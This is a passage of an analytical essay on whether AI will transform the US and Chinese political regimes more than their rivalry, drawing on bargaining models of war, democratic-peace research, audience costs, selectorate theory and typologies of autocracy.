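# How artificial intelligence may change the political systems of rival great powers, and what that does to their rivalry

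## The claim that AI will change the rivals more than the rivalry

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its chief competitor. Both are great powers, states strong enough to contest the international order. Most writers on AI and great powers ask which of the two will get ahead. In *Spirals of Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued instead that AI will transform the rival powers more than the rivalry between them. They reasoned that every government needs feedback on whether its policies work, and that machine learning distorts this feedback differently in democracies and autocracies.

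The claim challenges the view of AI competition as a race between contestants that do not themselves change. In that view, each country has a stock of inputs, the one with the better stock builds the better AI, and better AI brings economic and military superiority. In 2022 the argument was often about data and talent. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee had likened data to oil and China to OPEC, while optimists about the United States pointed to its universities and skilled workforce. The focus has since shifted to chips. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the combined power of the processors that train and run AI models) at about 75 percent in May 2025, with China second at 15 percent. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models to China's fifteen. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers,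 though the United States attracts the most talented. These comparisons leave out who governs each country and how.

In 2022, Farrell and his co-authors argued against seeing AI as a race, partly because they doubted that dominance in one use of AI, such as serving short videos to teenagers, would carry over to another, such as weapons. General-purpose models have weakened that objection. Segal notes that the American military used Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, to support its operations in Iran. A more modest doubt still stands. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already here, but concludes that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and could sometimes fail. The claim that AI will change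 the rivals more than the rivalry does not depend on either doubt. It could hold even if AI were fully general and easy to convert into power.

### Two regimes and three levels of explanation

A regime is the set of rules and practices that determine how a state's rulers gain and keep office and what limits they face. It outlasts any one government. The United States changed presidents in 2021 and 2025 under the same regime.

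American voters choose a president every four years and can re-elect that person once. Every two years they choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Congress can impeach and remove a president, though the Senate has never convicted one. It is easier to contradict a president than to remove one. Courts block orders, newspapers print leaks, and companies quarrel with the government in public. Segal describes one such quarrel, in late 2025 and early 2026, between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, so contradicting the government can bring penalties in the United States too.

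Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out. The party's Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members, formally elects the general secretary after a congress held every five years, but a much smaller group makes the choice beforehand. Xi Jinping has held the post since 2012. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the state presidency, and in October 2022, shortly after the *Foreign Affairs* essay appeared, Xi began a third term as party leader. Public criticism of him is dangerous, but officials still disagree in private. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes "security hawks" and "development boosters" disagreeing over whether Chinese firms should buy American AI chips.

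Anyone who says that such differences matter for war and peace is taking a side in an old argument. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war by whether they locate the main cause in individuals, domestic systems or the system of states. His phrases for these, as quoted in Pechlivanis's *Anarchy and War*, are "within man", "within the structure of separate states" and "within the state system".

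The danger over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, can be explained at each level. In May 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the United States would defend it. "There's only one person that knows that," Trump replied, and named himself, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). At the level of individuals, the explanation starts with what Trump and Xi each believe and want. At the level of domestic systems, it depends on why one person's answer counts for so much and who could overrule it. At the level of the system of states, no authority stands above Washington and Beijing to enforce a promise, so each must prepare for the other to break one.

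Waltz thought the levels worked together. In his view, the lack of any authority above states makes war possible, but leaders and domestic politics supply the causes of a particular war. The levels also affect each other. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that a leader's overconfidence has more room to shape decisions in personalist regimes, which are autocracies where neither the party, the army nor other elites effectively constrain the leader. The idea of an AI race is about the system of states, while Farrell and his co-authors were making a claim about domestic systems.

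### Two routes from AI to the rivalry

AI could change how the United States and China treat each other through either of two causal chains.

- The domestic route: AI → a change in who can inform, resist or remove the ruler → different choices about threats, risks and deals abroad → a different rivalry.
- The external route: AI → a change in relative military or economic strength → different estimates of what each side could win or lose → a different rivalry.

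AI can affect a rivalry by changing routine office work inside one government. A government that receives a million letters of complaint a year might replace the clerks who read them with a language model that writes a weekly summary. If the officials who set it up prefer good news, the summary may leave out complaints about an expensive quarrel with a neighbour. The ruler would then conclude that the public supports the quarrel and take a harder line, even though no weapon has improved and the neighbour is as strong as before.

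In a hypothetical example of the external chain, a navy uses AI to predict which engine parts will fail, so it repairs ships sooner and keeps a tenth more of them at sea. The rival's planners count the ships and revise their view of how a clash would go. The position of voters, parties, generals and censors does not change in either country.

AI acts through the external route if the rivalry would have changed even with both regimes held fixed, and through the domestic route if it would have changed even with relative power held fixed. Real cases will often involve both. The CNAS paper lists five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control, and "downstream political effects". Economic growth and military capabilities belong to the external route, while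 downstream political effects look mostly domestic. Influence over information could be either, depending on whether it wins a state support abroad or changes how people at home hold their rulers to account. Loss of control over an AI system fits neither route well, since it could harm both countries whatever their regimes or relative strength.

The domestic route also requires AI to alter the regime itself. When Chinese hawks and boosters argue over chips, domestic politics shapes the rivalry, but within the regime China already has. AI would alter that regime if, for example, it made one of those camps unnecessary to the leader or unable to get its reports read. Much of the evidence that domestic politics affects foreign policy is therefore of little use in judging whether the 2022 thesis is right.

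### What "more" could mean

The thesis is a comparison, and the word "more" in it can carry at least three meanings.

One reading of the claim is that AI changes the two regimes by a greater amount than it changes the rivalry. Farrell and his co-authors lean this way when they place AI's "biggest political consequences" in the feedback mechanisms that governments rely on. But the two kinds of change have no common unit. If a country moves from collective leadership to one-person rule while its share of world computing power doubles, no scale can show which change is larger. A rough substitute is to ask whether the regime has moved further from its usual historical range than the rivalry has.

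The claim could also be about timing, meaning that AI changes the rivals' domestic politics before it changes the rivalry. The essay hints at this too when it calls the effect on feedback the "most urgent question". This comparison is easier in principle because dates can be compared directly, although regimes tend to change gradually and observers may notice late.

The remaining reading of the claim is about what will explain the outcome of the rivalry. Someone in 2040 who wanted to know why the two countries fought, settled or remained hostile would learn more from what had happened to the two regimes than from what had happened to the balance of power. This reading matters most to anyone trying to forecast war or peace, and the essay's warning that AI could strengthen hawkish factions bent on conquest and lead to foreign policy catastrophes depends on something like it.

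The size of a domestic change need not match its effect on the rivalry. AI could upend American elections and public employment while both parties kept the same policy towards China. Yet a change as small as one adviser no longer daring to contradict a leader could decide a crisis. The order of the changes is also uncertain. Software might reach ministries and phones years before it reaches armed forces in a form that commanders trust, and a later shift in military power might then outweigh the effects of the earlier domestic changes. Or the rivalry could change first, since a new model can add to a state's hacking ability within weeks of its release and constitutions rarely change that fast.

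Explanatory weight is also hard to measure because the two routes may multiply each other's effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of war over a decade is 2 percent if AI alters neither the regimes nor the balance of power, 3 percent if it alters only the regimes, 3 percent if it alters only the balance, and 12 percent if it alters both. The regime change accounts for 1 point of the 10-point rise if we count it first, and 9 points if we count it last. The question of which route explains more then has no single answer, and a defender of the thesis would have to say which comparison they mean. Farrell and his co-authors did not separate the three readings. That is a minor fault in a magazine essay, but evidence for one reading does not automatically support the others.

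### AI and US-China relations in late 2026

AI has advanced a great deal since 2022. In May 2026, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, put the American lead in the most advanced models at a matter of months. It also cited Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of a largely autonomous AI espionage campaign in which China-affiliated hackers targeted 30 entities. The gap in chips appears wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not a neutral judge, said in November 2026 that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". Private money funds most of the American effort. By Segal's figures, private AI investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on nondefence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

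Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping during his visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "the standard guardrails", and when a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he answered "could be". Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no matching statement when the CSIS analysis appeared. The visit also did not settle the dispute over Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip that the Trump administration was willing to sell and that Beijing was discouraging its own firms from buying.

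Lee, in the DigiChina forum, traces part of the momentum for AI talks to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking ability. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, then began to worry that American firms would have such tools while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. This is a fairly clear example of the external route, because a shift in capability changed Beijing's estimate of its own danger without a change of regime on either side.

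When Xi visited the White House in September, the two governments turned their talks into a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

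The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged keeping AI under human control at all times, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. A fourth meeting of the year is due in Miami in mid-December.

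Farrell and his co-authors recommended some cooperation in 2022 because they thought AI endangered both kinds of regime and that the troubles of authoritarian governments were likely to spill over into democracies. The agenda Bessent described before Shenzhen is narrower. It covers testing advanced models before release, keeping them under human control, and sharing alerts about serious incidents, but it leaves out how AI may affect the information each leader receives and the restraints on each leader's power. Yet the truce itself depends on domestic politics. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, judged in May that a sturdier détente would require both presidents to restrain their own hardliners.

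## How domestic institutions shape a state's conduct towards its rivals

Any changes AI makes to the American and Chinese regimes will alter the rivalry only if the way a country chooses and restrains its rulers affects how it threatens, bargains and fights. Political scientists have tested for this effect statistically since the 1960s and found some strong patterns, though mostly in data on all the world's countries, very few of which are great powers.

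### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that knew how a war would end would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argued that an explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents such an agreement, and that showing a state might gain from war is not enough.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also causes losses worth a to A and b to B, in the same units as the prize. On average, fighting is therefore worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers peace if its share is above p − a. B gets the rest, so it prefers peace if A's share is below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war when A's share is between p − a and p + b. This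 interval is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the combined losses from fighting.

With even odds (p = 0.5) and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A grows stronger and p rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. A can demand more, but both sides still prefer a split in that range to war, so an unequal balance of power does not cause war by itself.

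Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach the deal. One is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and willingness to fight, and has reason to exaggerate both. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but one side cannot trust the other to keep it, for instance because the other will soon be much stronger. He was less persuaded by a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. States can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a bargain, and where they cannot, he suspected that domestic politics was the obstacle. Princes once bought and sold provinces, but nationalism later made that much harder. Taiwan looks like a modern case, since no Chinese leader could easily sell or share the claim to it.

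Fearon treated each state as a single rational actor and left out domestic politics, although he thought it "very important empirically". It is easy to add to the model by changing a, A's cost of war. A ruler who sends other people to fight may feel a cost of only 0.02 instead of 0.1. A's minimum then rises from 0.4 to 0.48, which narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If the ruler expects to gain personally from the war, through popularity or an excuse to arrest opponents, a can even become negative. With a net personal gain of 0.15, A's minimum is 0.65, and no deal exists because B will concede at most 0.6.

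Institutions can also affect what rulers believe. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.65, each wants at least 0.55 of the prize, and their demands add up to more than the whole. The bargaining range disappears once the two estimates sum to more than 1 + a + b. Rulers can disagree somewhat and still reach a deal if war is costly enough, but a badly informed ruler with a low personal cost of war has little margin for error.

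### Democracies rarely fight one another

The best-known finding about regimes and war is that countries with elected governments rarely fight each other. In 1964 Dean Babst examined 116 major wars fought between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. Most later studies have confirmed the pattern, according to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford literature review.

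Researchers now usually study dyads, which are pairs of countries observed year by year. They classify both regimes, record whether the pair had a dispute, and compare democratic pairs with the rest. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali did this for 1816 to 1976 and found that democracies started and joined disputes about as often as other states. Democracies seldom fought each other but did start conflicts with non-democracies.

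Something other than democracy may keep pairs of democracies at peace. Democracies tend to be rich and to trade a lot, and since 1945 many of them have been allied with the United States. Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, open finance and shared capitalist interests explain the peace. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found in 1995 that democratic pairs were not clearly more peaceful before 1914, which suggests that the later peace owed much to a common enemy in the Cold War.

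Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. They used reasoning from the dispute over smoking. Smokers developed lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers, and Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that a hidden cause, such as a gene, could account for this only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers. For the democratic peace, Imai and Lo found that the hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common in democratic pairs as in others. If, to use invented figures, 60 percent of democratic pairs and 10 percent of other pairs shared a powerful protector, that protector would be only six times as common among democratic pairs, far too little to explain the peace. Their test does not detect errors in how researchers code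 wars or regimes, but it does make the usual alternative explanations look too weak to account for the peace alone.

It is much less clear why democracies keep the peace with each other. Bruce Russett proposed that they extend their domestic habit of settling quarrels peacefully to other democracies, and that debate and checks on power slow any move to war. John Owen argued that liberal citizens and elites trust states they regard as liberal, and that they did not see Britain in 1812 or Spain in 1898 as liberal. Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues credit political competition, because an opposition can easily attack the case for war against another democracy. Democracy Action Lab considers the question unsettled.

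The finding that democracies rarely fight each other doesn't apply to the United States and China, because only one of them is a democracy. If American democracy failed, the two countries would therefore lose no protection against war with each other, though the United States and its democratic allies might. The finding would apply to the rivalry only if China became a democracy while the United States remained one.

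Some of the mechanisms behind the democratic peace also apply outside pairs of democracies. Potter, in *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk*, argues that the real advantage of democracies comes from limits on leaders, which force them to be selective about threats and fights. Autocracies with strong institutions can have such limits too. Elected leaders can also escape them, and Potter points to volunteer armies, drones that reduce the risk of casualties, and presidents who make international agreements without the Senate. Two years into the American campaign against Islamic State, Congress had still not voted for or against it.

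### Audience costs

Accountable leaders may also bargain differently because their threats are more credible. Fearon argued in a 1994 article that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, and that these audience costs are higher where voters can remove the leader. A rival who understands this will take the threat more seriously.

In the example with even odds, suppose A's president publicly demands a share of 0.55 and would lose 0.2 in domestic standing by taking less. Accepting 0.5 would then be worth only 0.3 to the president, which is worse than war at 0.4. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6, and B will concede if it sees this. But if B's leader has also sworn never to let A have more than 0.5, and would lose the same 0.2 by breaking that promise, no split satisfies both. They fight over a dispute they could have settled before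 they made these commitments. Fearon recognised that audience costs can make threats credible but can also trap two governments in a war.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of them. Leaders rarely made the kind of threat that would bind them. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had earlier studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that committed a previously uncommitted government. Publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders did what they had said, and they worried about national honour whether or not anyone had issued a threat. The autocrats being threatened did not reason about democratic politics as the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs appeared, the public had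 been hawkish from the start.

Audience costs are hard to study in real crises because, if they are high, sensible leaders avoid empty threats, and voters seldom have one to punish. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* makes this point. Survey experiments avoid the problem by using hypothetical crises. In the best known, Michael Tomz found in 2007 that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out altogether, by about 16 percentage points. This result may not hold in a real crisis, where the White House can offer excuses and the other side can help it save face.

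I doubt audience costs explain much about Taiwan so far. Trump said that only one person knew whether the United States would defend the island, which left him free to defend it or not. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders usually keep their options open in this way.

Even if the mechanism is real, more accountability does not necessarily mean more peace. *Democracies more prone to start wars* (Velasco 2018) describes work by Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco, who fitted a model of disputes to data on 125 countries from 1993 to 2007. In the model, raising a country's audience costs generally made it more likely to start a conflict, because opponents expected it to stand firm. Two countries with high audience costs tended to avoid conflict with each other, but had more trouble ending one that began. Audience costs were much lower in democracies with a rival that threatened their existence,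 perhaps because voters there care more about survival than about saving face. These estimates depend on the model, since nobody observes audience costs directly.

### Why leaders with large coalitions try harder in war

Selectorate theory starts from what a ruler needs to stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and colleagues set it out most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate (size S) is everyone who could in principle help choose the ruler. The winning coalition (size W) is the group whose support the ruler must keep.

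The ratio W/S, where W is the number of supporters a ruler needs and S is the number of people they can be drawn from, measures how safe it is to desert the ruler. A supporter who backs a challenger has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the new ruler's coalition. In an American presidential election, S is the electorate and W is a large fraction of it, so the ratio is high. If the leader of a one-party state needs 1,000 of the party's 100 million members, a deserter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of remaining an insider, so supporters stay loyal even when policy fails.

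W also determines how a ruler wins support. Private rewards, such as jobs and contracts, are divided among the coalition's members, so each gets more when the coalition is small. A public good such as national security benefits everyone, however large the coalition. Suppose a ruler at war has 100 units to spare. Spending them on the army would raise the chance of victory by 20 percentage points, and victory is worth 5 units to each supporter, so each would gain 1 unit on average. If the ruler instead divided the units among the supporters, each would get 10 in a coalition of 10 but only 0.1 in a coalition of 1,000. In this example, the ruler does better to hand out private rewards if the coalition has fewer than 100 members, and to spend on the war if it has more.

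Leaders with large coalitions should therefore try harder once they are in a war and be choosier about entering one, because they are more likely to lose office if they are defeated. The theory also accounts for the democratic peace without assuming that democracies are well-meaning. Two governments that would both fight hard, and both fear defeat, have strong reasons to negotiate. They have less reason to negotiate with a weak opponent, which fits the colonial wars that democracies fought. If AI lets a ruler stay in power with a smaller coalition, these incentives weaken.

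*Democracies at War* (2002), by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, reported that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. That fits the theory, but democracies may have won as much by choosing their opponents carefully as by making a greater effort. Michael Desch objected in the same year that many of these wars were mismatches or were won by alliances that included non-democracies, and that regime type explained little about who won. Another problem is that the measure of W overlaps heavily with ordinary measures of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the statistical method *The Logic of Political Survival* used to separate the two had biased its results. The theory seems to me more useful for working out a ruler's incentives than for producing reliable estimates.

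### Which autocracies start conflicts

For China, the most relevant research compares autocracies with each other. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) sorts them into four types, based on whether other members of the regime can hold the leader to account and whether civilians or soldiers dominate the regime. A machine is a civilian regime whose elites can punish the leader, and a junta is its military equivalent. A boss is a civilian leader whom nobody in the regime effectively constrains, and a strongman is a military one.

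Weeks argued that in "machines", where civilian elites can remove the leader, those elites are sceptical of using force and punish reckless adventures. In juntas, the elites are officers, who are readier to see force as necessary and effective, so they restrain the leader less. "Bosses" and "strongmen", her terms for civilian and military personalist leaders, face no elites who can remove them, and people who fight their way to unchecked power may be unusually violent and ambitious to begin with. Her results fitted the argument. Personalist and military regimes started more conflicts than machines did, and machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

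Personalist leaders are also worrying because they hear less disagreement. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* notes that they choose advisers for loyalty, and it cites simulated war games in which more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This overconfidence corresponds to the case in the bargaining model where the two sides' estimated chances of victory add up to more than 100 percent.

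Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, suspected that part of Weeks's pattern had a different cause. Countries with hostile neighbours have more occasions to fight, and they also build large armies, which can seize power. To separate the effects of regime and neighbourhood, he analysed 849,862 observations, each pairing a possible initiator with a possible target in one year. He measured whether the first country started a militarised dispute, a category that runs from threats of force to war. The figures below, converted from his coefficients, compare the odds of starting a dispute with those of a democracy.

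| Regime | Odds relative to a democracy, no control for rivalry | Odds with rivalry controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Boss (civilian, personalist) | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Strongman (military, personalist) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Junta (military, constrained) | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Machine (civilian, constrained) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Once Kim's model accounts for rivalries, most of the apparent belligerence of military regimes disappears, but that of bosses (civilian regimes under personal rule) remains. In Kim's preferred versions, which also allow for lasting differences between pairs of countries, a boss is about three times as likely as a democracy to start a dispute. This supports Weeks's argument about personal rule but counts against her argument about military rule. Kim also finds machines (civilian regimes without personal rule) more belligerent than Weeks did. In his preferred versions, they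 start significantly more disputes than democracies, at about one and a half times the odds.

When Kim separated territorial disputes from the rest, bosses stood out as belligerent and democracies as restrained only in the disputes that were not about territory. The most dangerous dispute between the United States and China, over Taiwan, is territorial, so it is the kind in which civilian personal rule made the least difference.

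### Where China under Xi fits

China has changed category over time. In *Jessica Weeks*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of her research, Weeks groups Mao Zedong with Saddam Hussein as a stereotypical dictator. After Mao died in 1976, senior leaders shared power more widely, and the party later adopted retirement norms and regular successions, which brought China close to what Weeks calls a machine. *Checks and Balances*, a course text built around her data, describes contemporary China as a good example of governance with several centres of power. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco likewise put China among the dictatorships with higher audience costs, because it had a legal means of replacing its leader in the period they studied. All these data are from before Xi took power.

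Specialists have since become more willing to call China's regime personalist, some sooner than others. Cheng Li argued in *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016) that collective leadership had survived Xi's rise. Susan Shirk, writing in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2018, described a return to personalistic rule. Later events support Shirk's view. Xi filled the top party body with allies in 2022, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

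Chinese officials still argue over policy, as the dispute about American chips showed, but a leader who listens to them may still be unconstrained. Weeks's test is whether the people around the leader could punish a disastrous decision. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, and insiders may not know until someone tries. My best guess is that China is now much closer to what Weeks calls a "boss" regime than to a "machine", though the party organisation could still matter in a succession or after a defeat.

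In Kim's preferred model with all the rivalry controls, the odds that a boss starts a dispute are about 2.1 times those of a machine. Applied to China, such a shift would roughly double the odds of its starting a dispute with a given country in a given year. I think this is a rough guide at best, because the estimate is an average over many countries, nearly all of them weaker than China, and most of the disputes it is based on fell far short of war.

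China's record is mixed on whether concentrated power leads to war. Under Mao it fought in Korea, against India and on the Soviet border, but it also invaded Vietnam in 1979, after the return to shared leadership had begun. It has not fought a full-scale war since, including under Xi.

### Regimes in transition

If AI helps to change a regime, the upheaval itself might affect how the state treats its rivals, whatever kind of regime follows. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in 1995 that democratising countries are especially prone to war. Old elites can appeal to nationalism to win new voters and stay in power, and weak parties, courts and newspapers do little to check them. Mansfield and Snyder found that between 1811 and 1980, states that went from full autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the following decade as states that stayed autocratic. They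 later narrowed the claim to incomplete transitions in countries with weak institutions.

Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson re-examined that narrower claim in 2009 and found that hardly any states with incomplete democratisation and weak institutions had gone to war. The statistical result depended on the wars that broke up the Ottoman Empire before 1914, and without them the relationship with war between states disappears. The mechanism may still have operated in particular countries, but a few related wars around one collapsing empire are weak evidence for a general law.

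Mansfield and Snyder's theory applies poorly to the present rivals, the United States and China. Its main mechanism is a sudden widening of political participation that institutions cannot handle, but the changes people most often fear from AI would concentrate power in one of those countries. The theory would become relevant if AI helped to bring down Communist Party rule.

### Ideological distance

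Leaders may also react to the kind of regime a rival has. Mark Haas, in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), argued that the ideological distance between two governments affects how threatening each finds the other. In his account, leaders fear that a hostile ideology will win followers in their own country, and they expect ideological opponents to become enemies eventually, even if relations are good now. Ideological opponents also misread each other's signals more easily. Owen's argument about perceived liberalism covers one case of this, the trust that liberals place in other liberals.

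Haas studied cases involving great powers between 1789 and 1989. They are fewer than a large dataset would contain, but more relevant to the United States and China. In the 1930s, many British and French conservatives resisted an alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany, while politicians on the left in the same countries, facing the same German army, were readier to accept one. The late 1980s offer an even more useful case. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, but in Moscow in 1988 he said that he had been talking about another time. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and the most visible change was Mikhail Gorbachev's programme of domestic reform.

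In an article published in the winter of 2000–01, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued instead that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the rivalry, so retreat made sense whatever Gorbachev believed. I think both causes were at work. Economic decline explains why Moscow wanted relief, but it does not explain very well why Washington relaxed while the Soviet Union still had its warheads.

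Haas's theory implies that if AI made the American regime more like China's, the ideological distance between them would shrink and they might fear each other less. The wider evidence gives this little support. David Altman and colleagues found in 2021 that similar regimes are not enough for peace, while higher levels of democracy did reduce disputes. China and the Soviet Union, both communist states, came close to war in 1969. Haas can explain their split by their doctrinal quarrels, but then ideological distance depends on finer differences than regime type and is harder to measure in advance.

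### The realist objection

Realists hold that great powers under similar pressure behave alike whatever their regime. No higher authority protects states, so one that neglects its power risks domination by one that doesn't. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz added that rivals imitate what works. In the realist view, governments that let domestic preferences interfere with competition suffer for it, and over time the remaining states arm, balance and bargain in much the same way.

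The Cold War supports this view. The American and Soviet regimes were very different, yet the two states behaved similarly in several ways. Each had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads at its peak, helped to overthrow governments in its own neighbourhood, and took care to avoid fighting the other directly.

Scholars who have studied individual crises disagree about whether shared democracy kept the countries involved from fighting. Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies nearly went to war. In one, the Trent affair of 1861, an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship, and Britain demanded their release and sent troops to Canada. Lincoln's government gave way. Layne thinks it did so because it could not risk a second war, and he found little in the records to suggest that either side thought democracies should not fight each other. Owen read the same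 crisis, and the Anglo-American dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96, as evidence that liberal opinion held the two countries back, so the documents can evidently be read either way.

There is also statistical evidence for the realists' view. In Kim's models, the hostility of a country's surroundings matters a great deal. Other things equal, rivalry by one measure multiplies the odds of starting a dispute by about 36, compared with about 3 for having a boss instead of a democratic government. This comparison overstates the effect of rivalry relative to regime type, because the measure identifies rivals partly by their past disputes, and so comes close to using disputes to predict disputes. Rivalry by a separate measure, based on whether leaders regarded each other as rivals, multiplies the odds by about 3, which is still as large as the effect of the most belligerent type of regime.

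I think realists go too far when they treat external pressure as if it dictated a state's response. Fearon pointed out that the absence of a higher authority does not by itself explain why states fail to reach a bargain they would both prefer to war. In the bargaining model, power and the costs of war set a range that contains many such bargains. Who governs can determine which one a state holds out for, how much risk it takes to get it, and whether it understands the odds. Only extreme pressure would remove that choice for a great power, as it did for the Soviet Union in June 1941, when Germany had already invaded. Britain was under much less pressure in 1938, when the cabinet and its critics disagreed about how to respond to the same German threat.

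### How much weight each link can bear

The democratic peace has the best evidence but the least direct use here, because it applies to pairs of democracies and China is not one. I would build on the link between personal rule and conflict. It survived a test designed to expose a weakness in the original finding, and China has plausibly been moving towards personal rule for a decade. I still have two serious reservations. The link was not apparent in territorial disputes, and there have been too few great powers to check the estimate on them separately.

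Even people who accept the basic logic of audience costs disagree about them, and it is unclear whether stronger audience costs would calm this rivalry or inflame it. Selectorate theory gives clear reasons why a ruler who needs fewer people's support might be less careful about entering wars, but I would not rely on the effects that studies have measured. The evidence that ideological distance matters consists of good case studies and little else. The claim about democratic transitions is the weakest of these.

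The thesis that AI will change the rivals more than the rivalry therefore requires more than the phrase "regimes matter" suggests. AI would have to change how far other people can restrain a leader, and the rivals would have to face decisions in which external pressure leaves them a real choice. Crises between nuclear powers probably include some such decisions, because neither side knows exactly at what point the other would fight.

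## What AI does to the information rulers receive

In the bargaining model, false beliefs about who would win a war, or at what cost, can lead two governments into one that both would have avoided with better information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect AI to make such beliefs more common, especially among autocrats. Their argument is mainly about how governments learn that a policy is failing, and they discuss war only as one possible consequence.

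### Governments as feedback systems

Farrell and colleagues borrow an idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who studied systems that act, observe the result and adjust. A thermostat does this, and so does a government when it adopts a policy, checks whether it works and changes course. Democratic governments get this feedback from elections, the press, opposition parties and protests. It is often inaccurate, since voters punish governments for things beyond their control and opposition parties exaggerate, but most of the people who provide it do not work for the government. When President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, private economists went on publishing their own estimates.

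Autocracies suppress many of these signals, because a free press or a legal opposition could also help people organise against the ruler. They rely instead on informers, petitions, secret opinion surveys and figures reported by lower officials. For decades, Beijing promoted local officials whose regions had fast economic growth. Many of them falsified the figures, or raised output quickly and left the debt and pollution to their successors.

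After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials bypassed the system and punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of the illness. They kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. Xi Jinping presented the campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, but later acknowledged that some officials had met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments.

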